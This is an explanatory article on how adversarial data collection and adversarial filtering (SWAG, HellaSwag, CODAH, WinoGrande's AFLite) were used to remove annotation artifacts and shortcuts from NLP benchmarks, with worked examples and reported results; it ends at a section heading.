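# Adversarial data collection and adversarial filtering as drivers of language model capability

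## How shortcuts in datasets inflated language model scores

Adversarial data collection (ADC) and adversarial filtering (AF) build language datasets out of examples that current models get wrong. In AF, an algorithm keeps the examples or answer options on which a model fails and drops or replaces the easy ones. In ADC, people write examples while a live model answers, and they earn a reward for correct examples that the model gets wrong. Both methods spread from 2018, after several research groups had found that models were scoring well on standard language tests partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. The people who built the new datasets wanted to remove those patterns and create tests that would stay hard for longer.

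### Benchmarks and two common tasks

A benchmark is a task with a fixed dataset and scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their models on equal terms. A model usually learns from one part of the dataset, the training set, and is scored on another part, the test set. Because the model has not seen the test set before, its score estimates how well it would do on new examples. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht call this the holdout method and warn that if a developer tries many models on the same test set and keeps the best one, its score overstates how good it is, sometimes substantially. Many datasets therefore include a separate development set for trying out models.

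Training and test sets usually come from the same source, so an accidental regularity in one also appears in the other. A model can then learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the dataset but is not the intended skill. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example in which a neural network learns to tell pictures of moons from pictures of stars, but each shape's position in the picture correlates with its kind. The network learns to classify by position. It scores well on test pictures from the same collection, and only an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a different source, exposes the shortcut.

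Much of the early evidence about shortcuts in language concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large English NLI dataset, the Stanford corpus (SNLI), built with about 2,500 crowd workers. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). The corpus has 570,152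 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and test.

Fine-tuning has since become the usual way to prepare a language model for such a task. A developer takes a model already trained on a large body of general text and continues its training on a smaller, labelled dataset. For example, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with two passes through the SNLI training set. It then labelled 91% of the test pairs correctly.

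In extractive question answering, a model reads a passage and a question and marks the answer in the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) collected 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage mentions that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Answers are scored in two ways. Exact match requires the model's answer to be the same as a human answer, ignoring punctuation and articles such as "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlap, and is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answer that is right and the share of the right answer that the model found. A model that marked "under gravity" would get zero for exact match but an F1 of 2 × (½ × 1) / (½ + 1), or about 67%. Humans scored an F1 of 86.8% on the SQuAD test set.

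### Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

In 2018, two groups working in parallel trained classifiers on only the hypotheses in NLI data and measured how often they predicted the right label. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees it should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which gets about 34% on SNLI.

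Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It got 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied premises, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the commonest label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and ran the check on ten datasets. The hypotheses alone beat the commonest-label guess on six. Some of their accuracies, in per cent, stand beside the best published scores of the time for systems that read both sentences:

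| Dataset | Commonest label | Hypothesis only | Best full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.28 | 69.00 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 35.45 | 55.52 | 80.60 |
| SPR | 65.44 | 86.57 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | 60.04 | 66.56 | 77.3 |
| SICK | 56.87 | 56.87 | 84.6 |

The first two MultiNLI figures come from its development set. On SPR, which White and colleagues had converted automatically from an older annotation project, a classifier that read only half of each example beat every published system that read all of it. On SICK and three other datasets, though, the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. Its largest proportional gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write, but Poliak and colleagues found no general relationship between how a dataset was made and how vulnerable it was to this shortcut.

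Gururangan and colleagues called the clues in the two written datasets annotation artifacts, meaning unintended patterns that come from how a dataset is made and give away the label. To find them, they scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction, as was "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Modifiers and clauses of purpose or cause were associated with neutral, because adding a reason is an easy way to write something plausible that the caption neither confirms nor rules out.

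All three habits appear in one SNLI item about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The entailed sentence is "There are at least three people on a loading dock". In the neutral sentence she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she is "not taking money". Several of the habits come from the worked example in the annotators' instructions, which includes animals, the word "outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

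To measure how much this had inflated the scores of real NLI systems, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a hard part, which it had not. DIIN, the best of three strong systems, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. That may be too strong, because the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard part by construction, so DIIN must be using the premise a lot to score as well as it does there.

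Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a model that can exploit clues in the hypothesis actually ignores the premise. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from hypotheses alone, so it could use such clues. They then took 300 SNLI test items that a shortcut model had answered correctly and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. RoBERTa predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% when the label went from neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%, well below the 91% it scores on ordinary items. Hypothesis-only scores therefore show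 that a model could ignore the premise, but whether it does must be measured separately. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up covering more tasks and datasets, found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

Gururangan and colleagues had already noted that deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and so becomes a clue to those labels. Deletion also removes examples that teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the patterns across labels, or having a baseline or adversarial system flag overused tricks while people write the examples. Within the year, SWAG, a multiple-choice test, did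 something close to the second idea by filtering its wrong answers against models.

### Breaking systems on purpose

A year before the hypothesis-only results, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked finished systems in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, where the best system had an F1 of 84.7, and added to the end of the passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One passage reports that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and a strong system correctly named him as the quarterback who was 38 in that game. After they appended "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

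A program did most of the work of writing these sentences:

1. It altered the question, swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms and names and numbers for near neighbours, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
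4. Crowd workers repaired the grammar and threw out sentences that were still faulty or that contradicted the true answer.

The attack then tried the remaining sentences on the system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from taking the worst of up to five attempts, since people make occasional mistakes anyway. With a single sentence picked at random, human F1 was 89.2, while F1 for the system in the Jeff Dean example fell from 80.0 to 46.9.

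An attack that could add any ten words, grammatical or not, lowered the average F1 of four models to 6.7. Word strings tuned against one model cut its F1 to 4.8 but left a model of another design at 58.4, whereas the grammatical sentences transferred between models quite well. Likewise, examples selected because one model fails on them may be hard in general or only for that model.

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the Build It Break It shared task, in which people created the adversarial examples. Builders submitted systems that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Breakers looked at the systems' output on sample data, then made a small change to existing review sentences, producing pairs in which they expected a system to get one sentence right and the other wrong. In the organisers' example,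 "I love this movie!" becomes "I'm mad for this movie!", which a crude system might read as a complaint. A breaker team's score was the share of its pairs that broke each system, weighted by that system's ordinary accuracy, so that beating a weak system earned less.

Four breaker teams faced six systems, and each system broke on between 24% and 29% of the pairs. Pairs that broke one system usually broke several. The two teams that wrote their changes by hand from linguistic knowledge did best, ahead of one that generated them largely by machine. The percentages may not be reliable, because the breakers supplied the labels themselves and the organisers found some of them questionable. Some pairs also differed by more than a small change. The breakers had no live model to write against, a feature that adversarial data collection later added.

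### From a collection of failures to a more capable model

These attacks were mainly diagnostic, but a dataset of model failures could also influence later models in three ways.

Adversarial examples can become training data, in the hope that models trained on harder examples will rely less on superficial patterns (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*). Jia and Liang ran an early trial with discouraging results. They retrained a SQuAD system on its usual data plus machine-made distracting sentences, and its F1 under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they used different fake answers and moved the distracting sentence from the end of the passage to the start, the retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for one trained on the original data alone. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a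 small set of fake answers.

A harder test can also direct research, even if nobody trains on it. When the best score is low, researchers can see room for improvement and develop new methods. Scores on SQuAD, for example, rose quickly after its release. Its creators' own system had an F1 of 51.0, a neural network from another group reached about 70 within months, and the best system a year after release reached 84.7. SQuAD also came with a large training set, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the test and how much from the training data.

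The last use is choosing between training recipes, and a test on which every candidate does well is little help with that. The three NLI systems that Gururangan and colleagues tested were 1.0 point apart on the easy part of SNLI and 3.3 points apart on the hard part, in the same order both times. But choosing by scores on hard examples improves models only if the ranking matches how they do elsewhere. If the test has artifacts of its own, picking the top scorer favors whichever recipe best exploits them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes a common complaint that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time and build models that exploit artifacts in the data.

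One dataset can be used to train, test and tune models. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write examples to fool a model. They added the examples the model got wrong to the next model's training set, released the test sets as a benchmark that could be updated as models improved, and chose one model's settings by its score on a development set of examples earlier models got wrong.

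Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs are unusual, shifted or chosen to cause errors. Capability is general competence across tasks, which researchers usually measure by average scores on many benchmarks. A model can gain one without the other, and Jia and Liang's retrained system gained little of either. For the datasets built since 2018, the question is whether selecting for model failure produced more robust models, longer-lasting tests, more capable models or some mixture, and whether any gain came through training, the direction of research or the choice between recipes.

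## SWAG and HellaSwag: filtering wrong answers until models fail (2018–2019)

Adversarial filtering first appeared with SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations). Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built it to test everyday physical common sense without the annotation artifacts that had turned up in SNLI and MultiNLI. In each of its 113,000 questions, the model must predict what happens next in a video. It is given a sentence and the noun phrase that begins the next one, and it chooses among four verb phrases to finish the second sentence. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong endings is "is in the crowd, watching the dancers".

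The right endings come from real captions. Zellers and colleagues took pairs of consecutive captions from two collections, one describing YouTube clips and one describing films, and used a parser to split the second caption into its noun phrase and verb phrase. The artifacts in SNLI had come from people writing sentences to order, so for SWAG a language model generated the wrong endings. The model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, trained on books and then on the captions. It generated 1,023 different endings for each context. They trained five copies on different parts of the data, so that no copy completed a context whose real ending it had seen. The generated endings tended to use words that suited the topic but to make little physical sense.

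But machine-written text has regularities, and a model could learn to use them to pick the caption that a person wrote. The SWAG paper proposed adversarial filtering to prevent this.

### The filtering algorithm

Zellers and colleagues call a dataset D adversarial for a model f if f does badly on held-out examples even when they come from the same source as its training data. They measure this with a leave-one-out error:

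I(D, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f with parameters θᵢ*, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}), where θᵢ* = argmin over θ of L(f with parameters θ, D \ {(xᵢ, yᵢ)})

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and N the number of examples. L is the loss, which grows as the model's predictions get worse. θᵢ* are the model's parameters after training on every example except the i-th. I is therefore the average loss on an example when the model has trained on all the others, and a high value means that patterns in the rest of the data do not help.

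The aim is to choose the wrong endings that make I as large as possible. Nobody can do this directly, because changing the endings of one context changes the model that every other context faces, and the choice is not something that gradient-based training can adjust. The algorithm approximates it with repeated random splits. Each context i has one real ending xᵢ⁺ and a pool of N⁻ = 1,023 generated endings xᵢⱼ⁻. Aᵢ is the set of k = 9 generated endings currently assigned to that context. One pass goes as follows:

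1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the filter model f on the training part to tell real endings from the assigned generated ones.
3. For each context in the test part, list the easy endings, meaning the assigned endings that f scores below the real one: Aᵢ^easy = {j ∈ Aᵢ : f(xᵢ⁺) > f(xᵢⱼ⁻)}.
4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused endings from the pool, each of which must score higher than the one it replaces.

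The passes continue until the process converges. The example below shows one swap for a context with three assigned endings instead of nine. The scores are invented, and a higher score means the filter model rates the ending as more likely to be real.

| Ending | Score (invented) | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ending | 2.0 | real | real |
| A | 0.3 | assigned | back in the pool |
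| B | 1.1 | assigned | back in the pool |
| C | 1.8 | assigned | assigned |
| D | 2.4 | in the pool | assigned, for A |
| E | 1.5 | in the pool | assigned, for B |

A, B and C are all easy because they score below 2.0, and the algorithm replaces two of them, say A and B, with D and E. The model had ranked the real ending first, but now it ranks D first and gets the question wrong. E scores below the real ending but above B, which is all step 4 requires. The next pass draws a new split and trains a new model on data that include endings like D. If that model learns to recognise them, D becomes an easy ending.

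The filter for SWAG combined four small models, and Zellers and colleagues designed them to notice style and nothing else:

- a small neural network that sees only the lengths of the context and ending and how predictable the language model finds them
- a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order
- a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of two to five words
- an LSTM that sees the 100 commonest words and replaces every other word with its part of speech

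The filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance over the passes. For speed, the first 100 passes used only the network based on length and predictability. Lowering that network's accuracy had little effect on the combined model, whose accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three networks joined the filter. Events that are implausible in any context, such as someone riding a horse using a hose, could also count as artifacts, but Zellers and colleagues chose not to filter for them, which affects what SWAG measures.

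A filter that keeps the endings a model rates highly will also keep some good ones. So crowd workers saw the real ending together with five endings that had survived the filter, rated each one as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. They rated 33.3% of the generated endings as likely, compared with 80.3% of the real ones. An item with its real ending as the answer went into the dataset only if the worker had ranked that ending first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. Generated endings that the worker had ranked first or called gibberish could not be used as wrong answers. After the first 1,000 examples, each item had one annotator. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents an example.

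Filtering had removed most of the crude clues. The fastText classifier that scored 67.0% on SNLI from hypotheses alone scored 29.0% on SWAG, where chance is 25%. The best system Zellers and colleagues tried, a strong NLI network called ESIM with word representations from the pre-trained model ELMo, reached 59.2%. Five crowd workers voting together scored 88%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since the filters used only the style of the second sentence, and suggested rerunning the procedure as better models appeared.

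### BERT on SWAG

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a pre-trained model that developers could fine-tune for each task. Its larger version, BERT-Large, scored 86.3% on the SWAG test set after three passes through the training set. OpenAI's GPT, an earlier model about a third of its size, had scored 78.0%. Human accuracy was 88%, but it was measured on only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about three points, so BERT's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of people. A single expert annotator, who was also the SWAG paper's first author, had scored 85%.

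In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how this had happened, first by varying the amount of training data. BERT-Large needed only 64 examples to beat the 59% accuracy that ESIM with ELMo had reached with the entire training set, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. So it brought something useful to the task and also learned a great deal from SWAG itself.

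To find out what BERT-Large had learned from SWAG, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on altered versions of the dataset. On the original version, it got 86.7% on the validation set. With the context removed, so that it saw only the four endings, it got 74.8%. When they kept the context but shuffled the words in each ending, accuracy fell by less than ten points. With the context removed and the words shuffled, it still got 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM with ELMo had scored on the original questions. They concluded that models such as BERT are "rapid surface learners", which during fine-tuning mostly pick up the stylistic differences between human and machine text.

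They then asked whether a better filter would have prevented this. They reran adversarial filtering on the YouTube captions with BERT-Large as the filter, once with endings written by SWAG's language model and once with endings written by GPT. With SWAG's endings, BERT's accuracy settled at roughly 75%, far above chance. With GPT's endings, it dropped below 30%. If nearly every ending in the pool contains artifacts that the filter can detect, swapping one ending for another will not remove them. Artifacts can therefore remain in a dataset either because the filter is too weak to detect them or because the generator is too weak to write endings without them.

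### How HellaSwag differs

HellaSwag (the added letters stand for Harder Endings, Longer contexts and Low-shot Activities) therefore used the best available generator, GPT, to write the wrong endings and the best available filter, BERT-Large, to select them. The new dataset kept SWAG's YouTube captions, dropped its film descriptions and added text from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, on subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. In one example about driving, a wrong ending is to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

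The WikiHow text allowed endings of different lengths. BERT's accuracy started between 70% and 90%, and filtering lowered it to about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three, since longer text gives a model more evidence. Longer text helps people too. Before any human checking, people got 93.5% on WikiHow items with two-sentence endings, where BERT got 41.1%. Endings for the YouTube captions averaged 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 41 for WikiHow. On the captions, BERT was near chance at 25.5%, but people got only 60%. Many of the short machine-written endings that fooled BERT were reasonable. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings, which fall in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of text that is ridiculous to people and hard for the best models to tell from real text.

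The researchers repaired the caption items through several rounds of human checking. Each worker saw the real ending and five filtered ones, and the researchers replaced any filtered endings the worker found realistic before the next worker saw the item. They also barred workers who tended to prefer generated endings to real ones. Human accuracy on the captions rose to 94%, and BERT's rose as well. The final dataset kept the 25,000 caption contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers were most likely to pick the real ending, for a total of 70,000 items.

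The results on the two test sets, in per cent, were:

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| People (five votes) | 88.0 | 95.6 |

Half of the HellaSwag test items come from activities or how-to categories that do not occur in the training set. BERT-Large scored 45.0% on these and 49.7% on items from familiar categories. It still outperformed the other models, although it had been the adversary used to select the items, which were hard for all the others too.

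The 48-point gap between BERT and people comes partly from how the items were chosen. The filter selected endings that BERT failed on, and human checks then selected items that people answered correctly. Such a test shows that there are many questions people find trivial that BERT cannot answer, but it is a poor measure of how far BERT trailed people on ordinary questions about everyday events. The human selection probably matters little for the WikiHow half, where people scored 93.5% before it began, but a lot for the captions.

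A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, and only 28% on the WikiHow items. Models trained on HellaSwag transferred better to SWAG, scoring 69% on its film descriptions, a type of text they had not seen. The HellaSwag paper takes the first result as evidence that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense. This is partly right, but the 34.6% score overstates the case because HellaSwag's items were selected to defeat BERT. A BERT trained on HellaSwag scored about 12 points higher, and that difference better measures what was lost in moving from SWAG to HellaSwag.

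### What the paper expected of later models

In the closing discussion, Zellers and colleagues ask how HellaSwag would hold up against models stronger than BERT-Large. Since they had no such model, they weakened the filter and tested BERT-Large on the result, using WikiHow items without the human checks. The stylistic filter from SWAG barely reduced BERT-Large's accuracy. When the filter was BERT-Base, which has a third of the parameters, BERT-Large scored 63%. They found this reassuring, since a stronger test model gains something but does not solve the task. The result could as easily be seen as worrying, because BERT-Large got about 41% on items that it had filtered itself, so testing a model one size larger than the filter raised accuracy by some 20 points.

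Their second estimate was of the computing power needed for human-level accuracy. They plotted the accuracy of the models they had against the time each would have taken to pre-train on a fast consumer graphics card of the day, fitted a line and extended it. The result was 10⁹ GPU-hours, more than 100,000 years on one card, "without algorithmic or computational improvements". They presented this as a rough estimate, and the fit rested on a handful of models. They also doubted that better algorithms would be enough, because all of them learn from the same kind of text. People seldom write down what everyone knows, such as that a wait at a red light lasts longer than two seconds, so a model might need an enormous amount of text to learn it. Progress soon outpaced the estimate. In July 2019, the month the paper appeared at a conference, RoBERTa, a model from Facebook AI, reached 85.2% on the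 leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept for the dataset.

The HellaSwag paper proposed that if later models did well only by finding new spurious patterns, researchers should use those models as the adversaries to build another dataset in the same format. The underlying task would count as solved only when this rebuilding became impossible, however many versions of the dataset had been solved. The paper argued that until machines could write well, there would always be endings that are wrong in ways people notice and models miss.

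The cycle can also stop because the generator becomes too good. The method needs a generator that can fool the filter but still writes nonsensical endings. The caption items had already come close to this limit, with machine endings so reasonable that people answered only 60% of the items correctly. A sufficiently good generator would mostly write endings that could happen next, leaving no wrong answers to select, whether or not models could reason about everyday events. *HellaSwag* treats the end of the cycle as evidence that commonsense inference has been solved, but it would be stronger evidence that the generator had improved. Researchers can avoid depending on the generator by dropping easy items instead of rewriting them. AFLite, a form of filtering that appeared soon afterwards and takes less compute, does roughly this.

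### What a test against machine-written endings measures

In SWAG and HellaSwag, the correct ending is nearly always the one a person wrote. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, pointed out that this is a confound, because a model could score well either by using common sense or by recognizing human writing. They found repeated words and other traces of machine writing that the filter had left in SWAG. In their own run, BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. These accuracies are lower than those in the HellaSwag paper, but in both sets of experiments the endings alone account for about four fifths of BERT's gain over chance.

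The endings-only result does not show that four fifths of BERT's ability on SWAG was an ability to spot machine text. A model trained on endings alone may use clues that the full model ignores, as Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises showed for NLI. *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) also makes a more basic objection, that ruling out an absurd ending without reading the context is part of common sense. In one of its examples, a man phones his mother to let her know that he is without his phone. No context could make that ending plausible, and rejecting it takes reasoning about phones. SWAG deliberately includes such implausible events, so a score from endings alone reflects both knowledge of what machine text looks like and knowledge of what cannot happen. The shuffling experiment separates the two a little. A model that gets 60.4% from scrambled words with no context is probably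 not reasoning much about events, although an odd combination of words can itself be a sign that an event is implausible.

CODAH used the same format but contained no machine-written text. University students, most of them studying computer science, wrote each question with all four endings and then saw how a BERT fine-tuned on SWAG answered. They earned extra course credit when the model was wrong, and the same amount again if it was still wrong after training on other students' questions. The dataset included all valid questions, even those BERT got right, and had 2,801 after cleaning. People answered 95.3% of them correctly. BERT trained only on SWAG got 41.3%, and GPT 38.1%.

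This evidence has the same weakness as the 34.6% on HellaSwag, since the students were trying to beat a BERT trained on SWAG. A comparison within CODAH is more informative. BERT trained on about 560 CODAH questions got 51.6%, or 63.2% if it had been trained on SWAG first. With four times as many CODAH questions, it got 67.5% without SWAG and 69.5% with it. So something BERT learned from SWAG carried over to questions written entirely by people. It may have been only familiarity with the format, since most of the advantage disappeared with more CODAH training data.

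Models could still often pick the right answer without the context when people wrote the wrong answers. BERT scored 52.2% on CODAH with the questions left blank in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to some mixture of artifacts, such as the length of the right answer, and endings that are ridiculous whatever the question, but their experiment doesn't measure how much each contributed.

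HellaSwag's wrong endings had passed a much stronger filter than SWAG's, but the strongest model in that 2019 filter was BERT-Large. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) ran ten newer models on the validation set with and without the context. None had been specially trained for the test, and most of the evaluations took the ending to which the model gave the highest average probability. On average, 68% of predictions stayed the same without the context, but this includes items the model got wrong both times, so it is a poorer measure than accuracy of how many items can be solved from the endings alone. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, got about 84% right with the context and about 62% without it, where chance is 25%. All ten models got the same 18% of items right from the endings alone.

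To find out why, Chizhov and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label every item, and checked a sample of its labels against people's. In 85.1% of items it found a wrong ending with an utterly implausible construction, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". HellaSwag's makers had wanted wrong endings that people would find ridiculous, and expected models not to notice. Once models did notice, they could answer many questions without reading the context.

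Bad grammar may be another clue, though a weaker one than it looks. In the labels, 24.1% of right endings and 68.6% of sets of wrong endings contain grammatical errors or typos. But each set has three endings, and if wrong endings had the same error rate as right ones, about 56% of sets would contain at least one error. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag is a weak proxy for commonsense reasoning and should not be used alone to choose the best model, though they grant that it gives some useful signal about models' general abilities.

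A recent experiment on a law exam suggests that the weakness comes from filtering against one model and can appear without machine-written answers. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 four-option questions from the test for Ukrainian appeal-court judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options, in eight random orders. He removed every question that Haiku got right five or more times, which left 8,128. Still shown only the options, Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below chance, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

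Most models did no better than Haiku. Of eighteen that had not been used for filtering, fourteen stayed within about three points of chance after a correction for their tendency to favour certain answer positions. The other four did clearly better, so the filter worked against most models but failed against some of the strongest. Ovcharov's preprint includes no human scores for comparison, and the blind score is as ambiguous for this exam as it was for SWAG. The options are complete statements about the law, and one wrong option differs from the right one by a single word that no Ukrainian statute would use in that place. Choosing correctly between them without the question may be a shortcut, but it takes some knowledge of Ukrainian law.

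## WinoGrande and AFLite: removing the examples that are easy to predict (2019–2020)

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite to filter a commonsense test in which each question has only two possible answers, both mentioned in the question. SWAG and HellaSwag had a pool of wrong endings to swap in, but WinoGrande did not, so AFLite was used to delete the easy questions instead.

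### From the Winograd schema to WinoGrande

WinoGrande is a much larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Experts wrote its 273 problems. Each asks what a pronoun refers to, and each has a twin in which a small change flips the answer:

- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large. (Answer: the trophy)
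- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small. (Answer: the suitcase)

Trophies and suitcases can both be large or small, so knowing which words tend to occur together is little help with that problem. For some other problems, it is enough. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" removed or, in the twin, repaired. People remove trees and repair roofs. Trichelair and colleagues found such associations in 13.5% of the WSC. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 several systems fine-tuned on Winograd-style problems had passed 90%. Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether these systems had common sense or had found shortcuts.

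Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote the new problems in pairs, for 40 cents a pair. People who invent many pairs from scratch tend to repeat themselves, so each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the two in a pair had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs are about two people of the same gender and others about two objects. The workers wrote about 77,000 problems in all.

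Three other workers then answered each problem. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a problem if at least two of the three got it right, if the workers agreed that one answer was clearly more plausible, and if the answer could not be guessed just from the words around the pronoun. About 53,000 problems, or 68%, met all three conditions.

### How AFLite works

These checks catch problems that look too easy one at a time. AFLite looks for patterns that show up only across thousands of problems.

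It starts by turning every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside a model. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 of the problems, used another 1,000 for validation, and threw all 6,000 away. The fine-tuned model then computed embeddings for the other 47,000 or so, and these stayed fixed from then on. The filtering has four parameters:

- n is the number of classifiers in each pass (64 for WinoGrande).
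- m is the number of examples each classifier trains on (10,000).
- k is the largest number of examples that one pass can delete (500).
- τ is the lowest score at which an example can be deleted (0.75).

One pass goes as follows:

1. Pick m examples at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings to predict the right answer. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results.
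2. Use the classifier to predict the answers to all the examples it did not train on.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are n classifiers, each with its own random training set.
4. Score each example by the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
5. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below τ.

The passes continue until one deletes fewer than k examples or no more than m remain. Only classifiers that did not train on an example contribute to its score, so a high score means that its answer can be predicted from other examples.

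The table below uses invented results for five examples, with n = 10, m = 2, k = 2 and τ = 0.75. In the first pass, each of the ten classifiers trains on two examples and predicts the other three, for a total of 30 predictions.

| Example | Right in first pass | Score | Outcome | Right in second pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | deleted | | |
| B | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | deleted | | |
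| C | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | kept | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| D | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | kept | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| E | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | kept | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

C scores above the threshold but survives the first pass because k is 2. In the second pass, new classifiers train on two of the three remaining examples. Without A and B to learn from, they get C right only half the time. No example reaches 0.75, so the pass deletes nothing and the process stops. If k had been 3, the first pass would have deleted C too, even though C was predictable only because of A and B. A smaller k therefore keeps some examples that a larger k would delete, but it requires more passes. Reducing WinoGrande from about 47,000 problems to its final size at 500 per pass takes about 70 passes, or some 4,500 classifiers, but linear classifiers on fixed embeddings take little compute to train.

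AF needs a generator to write replacement answers and a newly trained filter model in each pass. AFLite needs neither, so researchers can run it on almost any existing labelled dataset. But it can only choose among the examples it has, and it deleted about three quarters of the roughly 47,000 WinoGrande problems it was given.

### What the filter removed from WinoGrande

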